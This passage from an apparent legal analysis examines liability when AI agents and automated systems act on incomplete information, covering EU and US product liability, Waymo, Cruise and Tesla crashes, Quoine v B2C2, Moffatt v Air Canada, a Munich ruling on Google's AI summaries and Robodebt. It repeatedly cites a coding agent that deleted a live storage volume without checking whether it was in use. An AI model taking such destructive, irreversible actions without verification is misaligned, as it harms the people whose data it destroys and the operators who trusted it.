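These tests apply only if the agent is a product. The third Restatement defines a product mainly as tangible personal property sold commercially, which does not obviously include software running in a data centre. American courts have disagreed for decades about whether to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to an encyclopaedia of mushrooms that had misled readers into eating poisonous ones. Other courts had already applied it to faulty aeronautical charts, reasoning that the charts were mass-produced or potentially dangerous. Chagal-Feferkorn thinks decision-making algorithms are more like the charts, since companies sell them in large numbers and their errors can kill.

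Later cases are also split on whether software counts as a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that a risk-assessment tool used in New Jersey bail decisions was not a product under that state's statute. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot app proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expression in its conversations. That case settled in January 2026, before an appeals court had ruled on the point. Product liability is mostly state law, so in 2026 the answer still depends on the state and on how the claimant describes the fault.

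An agent that deletes a volume may be easier to classify than a chatbot, because the complaint concerns what the software did rather than what it said. The salons would still face the usual bar on recovering purely financial losses, which also applies in product liability.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) favors letting courts adapt general legal principles to new technology. He argues that legislators cannot predict how technology will develop, and that large companies tend to shape the special rules written for them. But waiting for courts may leave developers and victims unsure for years which rules apply, particularly if the most important cases settle.

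### Chagal-Feferkorn's case for taking some algorithms out

Even if software is generally a product, some algorithms may be unsuited to product liability. Several scholars have suggested using autonomy to identify them, but Chagal-Feferkorn finds it too complicated and erratic to use. A robot vacuum cleaner replaces a human cleaner and chooses its own route, yet hardly anyone thinks it needs special liability rules. A satnav merely assists a driver who knows the neighbourhood but effectively chooses the route for the same driver in a strange city.

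She proposes starting from the purposes of product liability, which include making products safer, compensating victims and not discouraging innovation. If holding the manufacturer liable would serve those purposes, the system should count as an ordinary product. If the system's features make that difficult, it is what she calls a "thinking algorithm", which may need other rules. For safety, she looks at how far the manufacturer can foresee and control what the system does, since a company cannot easily prevent harm it can neither predict nor influence.

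To assess this, she divides a decision into the four stages of the "OODA loop": observe, orient, decide and act. Product liability becomes less suitable as a system carries out more of these stages in ways that people have not fully dictated.

- **Observe.** A traditional satnav uses maps that its manufacturer supplied. The navigation app Waze also relies on reports from millions of drivers, whom its maker cannot control and some of whom may lie. On the other hand, Waze learns of a closed road much sooner.
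- **Orient.** The system gives weight to each piece of information. Waze's maker sets those weights in advance, for instance by ignoring suspicious reports. A future radiation machine might learn for itself how much a patient's allergies matter.
- **Decide.** The machine might have to choose between a dose that succeeds 90% of the time but causes 3,000 units of harm when it fails, and one that succeeds 80% of the time and causes 1,000. The dose with the lower success rate has the lower expected harm, at 200 units against 300. The machine may also be less sure of its figures for one dose than for the other.
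- **Act.** The system carries out its choice. Even a drill does this, but a person has settled everything that comes before.

An advantage of her approach is that applying it means asking who could have supplied or controlled the information. The booking firm's coding agent would score as a thinking algorithm at several stages, since it chose which records to open and how much the volume's name mattered. But its developer could easily foresee that agents would encounter misleading names, and could have required a lookup before every deletion. A developer may be unable to control how an agent weighs ten thousand files but still able to control whether it runs a particular command, so it seems better to apply her test to the particular failure than to the system as a whole.

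If less control meant less product liability, companies would also have an incentive to build systems whose behaviour they could not predict. Other rules would have to replace the lost liability, and Chagal-Feferkorn has argued elsewhere for judging such systems by a standard of reasonableness. European legislators have instead kept unpredictable systems within product liability.

### The revised European directive

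The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products first put on sale or into use in the EU on or after 9 December 2026. (The original text said "after" that date, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction made the start a day earlier.) Older products stay under the old rules unless an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies them, in which case the modified version counts as newly placed on the market. An agent first sold in 2025 could come under the new rules if a later update changed it enough.

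The directive expressly includes software as a product, a point disputed in American law. This applies whether a customer installs the software or uses it as an online service. Providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Information is not a product, and neither is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the software.

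A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer expectations test, but courts are to consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, so it does not matter whether a bystander knew anything about the product. The claimant does not have to prove a reasonable alternative design, though evidence that the product lacked an easy check would surely help. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, foreseeable uses, likely interaction with other products and ability to learn after sale.

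On the learning factor, the preamble says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm", though the claimant must still establish a defect. The preamble also says that manufacturers are not responsible for failures in an internet connection, but that a product that depends on one and becomes unsafe when it drops out could be defective. By the same reasoning, people may be entitled to expect an agent to stop when it cannot find out whether a volume is in use.

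Warnings protect a manufacturer less than they might in a negligence case. A developer cannot make a defective agent safe by listing everything that could go wrong. If an intruder exploited a weakness that made the agent defective, the developer still owes the victim just as much, although a court may reduce the award if the victim was also at fault.

The salons would still get nothing under the directive. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they do not use for work, not for purely financial loss. A sole trader who lost files containing both family photographs and client bookings could not claim for them either, because the directive excludes data with any professional use. If an agent deleted a family's private photo archive, the family could claim, unless they could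 restore the archive from a backup at no cost.

### How claimants can get the missing evidence

If that family sues the developer, it still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once it shows that its claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The developer may also have to compile new documents from information it already has, in a form the family can understand. For example, the developer's test results could show how often the agent deletes files without first checking for backups. Disclosure must be proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets.

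Courts must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, which includes lacking a log that the law requires;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes in ordinary use.

In Europe, as in the United States, a sensible deletion is not an obvious malfunction. The family's best option may be a further presumption for technically complex cases. If proving the defect or the causal link remains excessively difficult after disclosure, the family need only show that the defect or the link is likely. It does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof hard. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with tests showing that the agent normally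 checks.

These rules close much of the information gap between victim and developer, but they apply only to the parties in the lawsuit. A deployer that ran the agent but isn't being sued may hold the only complete log of what the agent read. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

### What nobody could have known

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so neglecting the research is no excuse. The defect itself must have been undiscoverable, not just the particular danger. The developer could not have known that one booking firm had put live data on a volume called "test", but it could have discovered that its agent sometimes deletes volumes without checking them. The defence would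 therefore fail in most cases like this one, though it would help with a new kind of failure that no known test could have exposed.

Software complicates the timing because a manufacturer retains control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. The directive refers to knowledge when the manufacturer placed the product on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Suppose a developer releases an agent in January, researchers publish a previously unknown flaw in March, and the agent deletes a family's photographs in June. Because of the "or", the developer might be able to argue that only what was known in January counts. But the preamble refers to knowledge during the period of control, which suggests that a developer who could have sent an update in April cannot defend itself by showing that nobody knew of the flaw in January.

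A separate defence covers defects that arose only after the sale. Developers will often be unable to use it, because it does not apply when the defect comes from software, updates or a lack of updates needed for safety, if these were within the manufacturer's control. The directive does not require developers to issue updates, but a developer that could have issued a necessary one and did not may be liable for the result.

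Countries can also remove the development-risk defence, within limits. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A developer may therefore have to compensate the victim of a harm nobody could have foreseen in Finland, but not in Germany.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August, when Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Slovakia has since finished. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which has entries up to 27 November, lists Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as still working on drafts or bills.

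Germany's Bundestag passed a new product liability act in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The government's bill, published by the Bundestag, covers software no matter how a company supplies it and expressly includes the makers of AI systems.

Delay in passing national law matters because a directive does not by itself create claims against private companies. Until a late country passes its own law, its courts must apply the older national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they can. To avoid a gap, Bulgaria's draft law would cover products sold from 9 December even if parliament passes it later.

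### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a companion measure in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies that supplied or used high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence about those systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output or its failure to produce an output. The Commission announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

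The withdrawal leaves no common EU rules of proof for fault-based claims over AI. That matters most when the careless party is a deployer that gave an agent too much permission or too little information, because product liability mainly targets manufacturers. It also matters for businesses, and for people whose loss is purely financial or comes from discrimination or a breach of privacy. They can still sue under national law or other European legislation, but the help they get with proof will vary by country.

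Under the proposal, a coding agent that tidies storage would probably not have counted as high-risk, so the special disclosure rule would not have applied. A court could have presumed causation only if it found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The salons would still have had to establish fault by showing that someone should have checked the volume.

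## How are driverless cars judged for what they could not see?

Courts and regulators have probably had more practice judging driverless cars than any other kind of AI agent. A car can drive at a speed that suits everything its sensors detect and still hit someone who was hidden a second earlier. Because the cars record their sensor data, investigators can usually tell what information the software had when it acted. They still have to decide what it should have inferred about what it could not see.

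### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on Friday 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, develops the driving software and runs the taxi service, so it is both developer and deployer. The fullest public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

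The car had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north, empty, at 17 mph. Five vehicles in the opposite lane were queuing for the stop sign. The girl got out of the last one on its far side, went round its front and hurried across the street through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

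Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), a blog post from the following week, says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so if both figures are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph.

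The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls of unsafe vehicles, opened an investigation on 28 January. Its opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2026), is mostly about how the car behaved before it braked. The agency wants to establish whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given how close it was to a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians nearby. It has since asked Waymo to explain how its cars identify school zones and detect groups of children, and to provide video of the 30 seconds before contact.

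The two agencies describe the scene differently. In its notice, NHTSA says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, with several other double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, describes an ordinary line of traffic at a stop sign. A driver has more reason to expect children to climb out of double-parked cars than out of a line of traffic, though the difference is small outside a school at half past eight.

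Neither investigation has produced a finding of fault. The NTSB has not stated a probable cause, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned the NHTSA investigation on 9 November without reporting any result. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reported that the NTSB had cleared the car of recklessness, but the NTSB's preliminary account contains no such conclusion.

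### How much a slower approach would have helped

A simplified calculation shows how close the car came to stopping. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with every foot it travels. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph took the square from 289 to 36, a fall of 253. With the same braking from the same point, a car could have stopped completely if its speed had been no more than

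√(17² − 6²) = √253 ≈ 15.9 mph.

The collision happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone, where the limit rose to 25. If the car had held 15 mph for those 40 feet, it would have stopped with roughly a foot to spare, assuming hard braking on a dry road. (Its speed does not show that it had broken the 15 mph limit, because a car accelerating gently can gain 2 mph in about 15 feet.)

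The calculation leaves out the time the software takes to react and the brakes take to reach full force. A slower car covers less ground in that time, so the true threshold is probably a little higher than 15.9 mph. Waymo's speeds are also approximate. The girl had crossed almost the full width of the car when its right side hit her, so a car that arrived a fraction of a second later might have missed her without stopping.

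By the same arithmetic, the imaginary human needed only 37% as much distance to slow from 17 mph to 14 as the car needed to slow from 17 to 6. If both braked equally hard, at about 80% of the acceleration of gravity, the human started braking roughly a quarter of a second later. But even with those slower reactions, a human driving at about 12 mph would have stopped in time. Whether the car did better than a good driver therefore depends on how fast a good driver would have been going.

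### What Waymo's human-driver model measures

Waymo's usual benchmark is a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which is probably the source of the 14 mph figure. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a sober driver who never looks away from the danger, which no real driver manages all the time. The model also gets the best result from braking, swerving left and swerving right, while a real driver has to choose one. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, a NIEON driver responding to someone else's mistake would have reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

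Waymo requires its software to match or beat the NIEON model within each group of similar scenarios, and it gives NIEON quicker reactions when the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist. This is a demanding test of reflexes, but it covers only emergencies that someone else starts by doing something surprising, with response time measured from that surprise. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that ordinary traffic often has no clear moment from which to time a driver's response, so researchers time it from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected.

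That is a sensible way to measure reactions, but it doesn't test whether the driver's expectations were reasonable. A driver who thought a child might run out would have slowed down before any surprise. Kusano and colleagues call this testing one of many methods Waymo uses, so the company may well assess approach speeds elsewhere, but the 14 mph comparison cannot show that 17 mph was a careful speed.

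### Whether the school and the queue called for caution

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, makes this objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, arguing that careful drivers adjust to the risks apparent in a situation and that a child emerging between vehicles at school drop-off is an ordinary event. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

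Nobody thinks the car could have seen the girl through another vehicle, but people disagree about whether what it could detect, such as the school and the queue, was evidence that a child might be hidden there. The car had just completed a drop-off at the school, so it can hardly have lacked information about its location.

A British court has treated a stopped vehicle as evidence that someone might be hidden behind it. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old girl in Scotland got off a school minibus and stepped out from behind it into the path of a car doing about 50 mph, within the speed limit. The trial judge found the driver negligent because he should have slowed down in case a child ran out, and at a reasonable speed he would have missed her. The girl had also been careless, and the UK Supreme Court eventually divided responsibility equally.

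California's basic speed law also forbids driving faster than is prudent for the visibility and traffic, even below the posted limit, so driving at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone is not necessarily careful.

Waymo also has a reasonable case. The car was already well below the speed limit, and police told Santa Monica Daily Press that the girl had apparently crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard on duty. If every car slowed to 12 mph beside anything that could hide a pedestrian, city traffic would move very slowly.

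But Waymo could limit the precaution to schools at drop-off time. Slowing from 17 mph to 12 over 300 feet adds about five seconds to a trip. Under the Hand formula, that is a very small burden to weigh against the chance of seriously injuring a child, even if that chance is tiny on any one trip.

Waymo also had particular reason to be careful around schools. According to Claims Journal, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars around school buses. In one, a car stopped briefly, then set off while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025, the month before the Santa Monica collision. NHTSA opened another inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Koopman thinks Waymo, already criticized for the bus violations, should arguably have kept its cars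 away from school drop-offs.

### The Cruise car that misread its own collision

In the Cruise crash, the car's own cameras could have supplied the fact it was missing. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at around 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

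Pulling over after a minor side impact is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise's software had classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled the car over as designed. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a side camera had captured the woman's legs until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

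Staying put while a remote employee looked at the camera images would have blocked a lane for perhaps a minute or two. After a collision involving a pedestrian, the need to find out where the pedestrian is justifies blocking a lane for that long. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how the software responded to such collisions.

Cruise suffered at least as much from what it told regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger to the public and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting the cars' safety. The department said Cruise had first shown it only video that ended before the dragging, while Cruise maintained it had shown the whole recording. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its early crash reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty, and later a $500,000 criminal fine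 after admitting it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The injured woman settled with Cruise, so no court decided whether the attempt to pull over was negligent. The fines were for withholding information from a regulator, which is much easier to prove than a flaw in how software interprets a collision.

Sometimes a car has the relevant information, classifies it correctly and drives on anyway. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) describes an empty Waymo car that detected floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026. The car identified the water as possibly too deep but only slowed down before driving into it. A company would struggle to defend that as a reasonable choice on incomplete information, since the uncertainty about the depth was the reason to stop.

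### Benavides v. Tesla and the inattentive driver

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver is supposed to notice whatever it misses. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

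In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the claimants argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, and said that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that the design was defective and the warnings inadequate. The jurors assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. They set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal.

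McGee could have learned what he needed to know by looking up, which may be why the jury gave him about twice Tesla's share of the fault. But Tesla had information from many drivers about how people used Autopilot, and could foresee that some would look away. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. A fully driverless car would have no driver to take two-thirds of the fault, although a company could still share it with a careless pedestrian or the driver of another car.

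The claimants also struggled to get evidence. An expert had to recover a key crash recording from the car's computer, although the car had sent a copy to Tesla soon after the collision.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that British roads are safer with them than without them. A careful and competent driver is a tougher benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting.

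British criminal law already uses the same phrase to define careless driving. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a court considers the circumstances a driver knew about and those the driver could be expected to be aware of, which is much the same idea as constructive knowledge. The Highway Code, which courts can take into account, tells drivers to go slowly past parked vehicles and warns that children may run into the road near ice cream vans. If regulators read the 2024 Act the same way, they will have to look at how a car approached a hazard as well as how hard it braked.

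Other benchmarks use similar words for a narrower test. The United Nations rules on automated lane keeping, which many European countries and Japan apply, include a model driver for when another vehicle cuts in. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) links the word "careful" to perceiving risk in time. But the model driver's reaction time begins only once the other vehicle has started to leave its lane, so this benchmark, like NIEON, does not account for anticipating the danger before then.

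### How far a good overall record helps

Waymo's best argument is its overall record. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Hawkins reports a company figure of 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury. Both figures come from Waymo and depend on choosing a fair human comparison. Even so, a reduction close to this size is a strong reason to allow the cars on the road.

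A fleet's safety record is a much weaker answer to someone injured in a particular crash. American rules of evidence generally prevent drivers from using a clean record to prove they drove carefully on a given day. A fleet's record is more informative than a person's, but it can still hide a missing safeguard, as with the coding agent that lacked a $1 lookup. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars had 180. If slowing down near schools would have prevented five of the 180, the reduction would have been 82.5% instead of 82%. Preventing those five crashes might still have been well worth a few seconds per trip.

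Kusano and colleagues recognise that good overall results can hide poor ones in particular scenarios, so Waymo compares its software with NIEON group by group. Koopman thinks school buses are such a case. He says the available data suggest that Waymo's cars may be about ten times worse than human drivers around school buses, which could be true even if the 82% figure is correct.

The overall record becomes more useful if the proposed precaution has side effects. Driverless cars that slowed sharply near schools might cause more rear-end collisions, and fleet data could show whether those outweighed the injuries avoided. Waymo is best placed to find out, because it has recordings of its cars passing schools. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each car has driven through a school zone, which would help investigators calculate an accident rate for school zones alone. The safety researcher Missy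 Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that Waymo should also release the Santa Monica video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged. That would let outsiders judge how much warning the car had.

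## How have courts treated automated decisions made on partial or wrong information?

Courts have also dealt with software that trades, gives advice, claims debts and picks out suspects. Most of it was simpler than a modern AI agent. Some only followed fixed rules, and a person often took the last step. But these cases raise the same question as the deleted volume, because the software acted on partial or wrong information that one of the parties could have corrected.

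### A trading program with no prices to read

On 19 April 2017, a trading program sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 250 times its market price on an exchange owned by Quoine, a Singapore company. The program belonged to B2C2, an English market-maker, meaning a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell. The companies' dispute led to the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), much of which concerns whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract.

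B2C2's program calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on Quoine's exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, realised that the program would stop if the exchange ever had too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

Quoine made about 98% of the market-making trades on its own exchange, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April it changed some passwords but forgot to update this program to match, so the program lost its outside prices and stopped placing new orders. The old orders ran down over the next six days. Quoine's system then calculated from the few that remained that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was soon B2C2's fallback price. B2C2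 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether that would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin.

B2C2's program had no market price and no information about why the orders had disappeared. Quoine could most easily have found out why, since it had changed the passwords and could see that its own program had stopped placing orders. B2C2 could have supplied the price from the other exchanges it traded on, and could easily have written a rule against selling at 250 times that price. But that rule would have protected the buyers rather than B2C2, and in Singapore the parties to a contract do not owe each other a duty of care.

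Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it, or should have known. But nobody at either company knew the trades were happening. The majority reasoned that both programs were deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input, so the court had to look at what the programmer knew between writing the program and the moment of the contract. If Boonen had learned of the fault on 15 April and left the program running to profit from it, that would have counted against B2C2. His email to Quoine on the morning after the trades, headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", came too late to count.

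The test was therefore whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or should have known that only someone acting by mistake would ever accept it, and whether he meant to exploit that. The trial judge found that he had mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority agreed, adding that he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm". It also held that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contract. Quoine's terms made filled orders irreversible, so it had broken its contract by cancelling. A risk statement on its website mentioned cancelling trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this gave it no right to do so.

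Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Everyone who saw them, including Boonen, recognised an error at once, and undoing them would have harmed nobody who had relied on them. He wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and pointed out that the same thing could happen without any fault, for instance if a mouse ate the cable that carried the prices.

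Mance's test gives more protection to the victim of an error that nobody foresaw. Under the majority's test, a programmer who gives little thought to when a fallback might operate faces fairly little legal risk, although constructive knowledge still counts. The majority's reasoning also depends on the programs being deterministic. A language model can respond differently to the same facts, and no programmer writes out its choices in advance. The trial judge expected the law to develop once a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own".

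The majority counted the knowledge of whoever was running the program as well as the programmer's, and this part of the ruling would carry over to AI agents quite easily. In the salon case, a court following this approach would also count whatever the booking firm learned up until the deletion.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada did not allow claims after travel, and the answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt bought two last-minute tickets between Vancouver and Toronto for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, then applied for the reduced fare, which Air Canada refused.

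British Columbia's online small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and carelessly made, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a customer.

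Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot, so it is unclear whether the chatbot had an outdated policy or misstated the correct one. Either way, the airline had the correct policy and could have made sure the chatbot's answer matched it. It mainly argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot told customers, which Rivers took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the website.

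Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site. Checking would have taken one click, but nothing about the chatbot's answer gave Moffatt a reason to doubt it. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another or check them against each other. Customers would have to check every answer, whereas the airline could correct the chatbot once for everybody. If the answer had carried a clear warning that it might be out of date, Moffatt's reliance on it would have been harder to defend.

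The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the tickets would have cost at the bereavement rate. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the rate was about $380 each way. The airline offered no other, so Rivers used that figure. With taxes and charges, the two flights should have cost $979.48, which made the damages $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

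*Moffatt* is a much weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Small-claims tribunals do not bind other courts, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. The tribunal found a lack of reasonable care without any evidence of how the airline had built or tested the chatbot. The wrong answer and the lack of an explanation were enough to establish liability, which is close to strict liability. An airline that could show careful testing might do better in another court.

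### Google's summary of a Munich publisher

Google's search summaries are a harder case because they draw on websites Google does not control. On 20 January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", a combination Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI-generated summary began with "yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It said the publisher trapped customers in subscriptions they had not knowingly bought, and it connected the publisher with unrelated companies.

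The software had found complaints about the publisher on review sites, along with a law firm's warning about a different company. It had no evidence that the two companies were connected, and none of the pages it linked to connected them. Google could have discovered this by comparing the summary with those pages. The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February and again through Google's online form, but a similar summary appeared on 10 February. Later summaries included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, so the software was able to distinguish them.

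In May the regional court LG München I (2026) granted an interim injunction forbidding Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German courts do not expect a search engine to check the pages in its ordinary results beforehand, only to act once someone points out an obvious violation. This is because it has no contact with the people behind those pages and the internet would be barely usable without search engines.

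The Munich court thought summaries were different. Google's software had worded and arranged them itself and included claims that no other website had made. Google could check them against their sources without contacting anyone, and people could still search the internet without them. The court also worried that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the websites had never made the false statement. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

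Like Air Canada, Google argued that users could check the information themselves. It also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that people are generally liable for false statements even if a reader could have found out the truth, as newspapers are for a misleading front page. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to read all the linked pages. Google told The Decoder that it designs the summaries to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That description fits this case poorly, because the summary made a connection that none of the linked pages contained.

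In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) welcomes the ruling and compares it with *Moffatt*, arguing that companies should answer for AI as they would for human writers. He estimates that if one summary in ten contains a mistake, Google produces about 16,000 faulty summaries every second. That assumes every search produces a summary, so the real number must be lower. But even 1% of his estimate would be 160 a second, too many for people to review, so any check would have to be automatic. The court had automatic checks in mind as one possibility.

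The ruling is narrower than some headlines implied. The court awarded no damages, and it did not decide whether Google had been careless, because an injunction of this kind does not require fault. It also did not decide whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained and Google still had not checked.

*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on 15 June that Google was set to appeal. An appeal against an interim injunction can go no further than Munich's higher regional court, so Germany's top civil court could consider the question only through a full lawsuit. The law firm SKW Schwarz finds that the court in a second German case took a different approach. A Canadian court may also have to consider the issue. Schneier notes that the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely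 identified him as a sex offender.

### Robodebt and the averaged income

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a simple calculation to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme, known as Robodebt, involved no AI. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. If the result was higher than the income the person had reported while on benefits, the scheme treated the difference as evidence of overpayment.

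Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, which can't be worked out from a yearly total. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging the A$26,000 total over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing, so an honest claimant would appear to have hidden A$13,000.

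The government had the legal power to ask employers or banks for the real figures, and its staff had often done so before the scheme. Under Robodebt, it avoided that work by asking recipients to prove the calculation wrong. Some had to find payslips from years earlier. People who did not respond, perhaps because they had moved house, could receive a debt based on the average alone.

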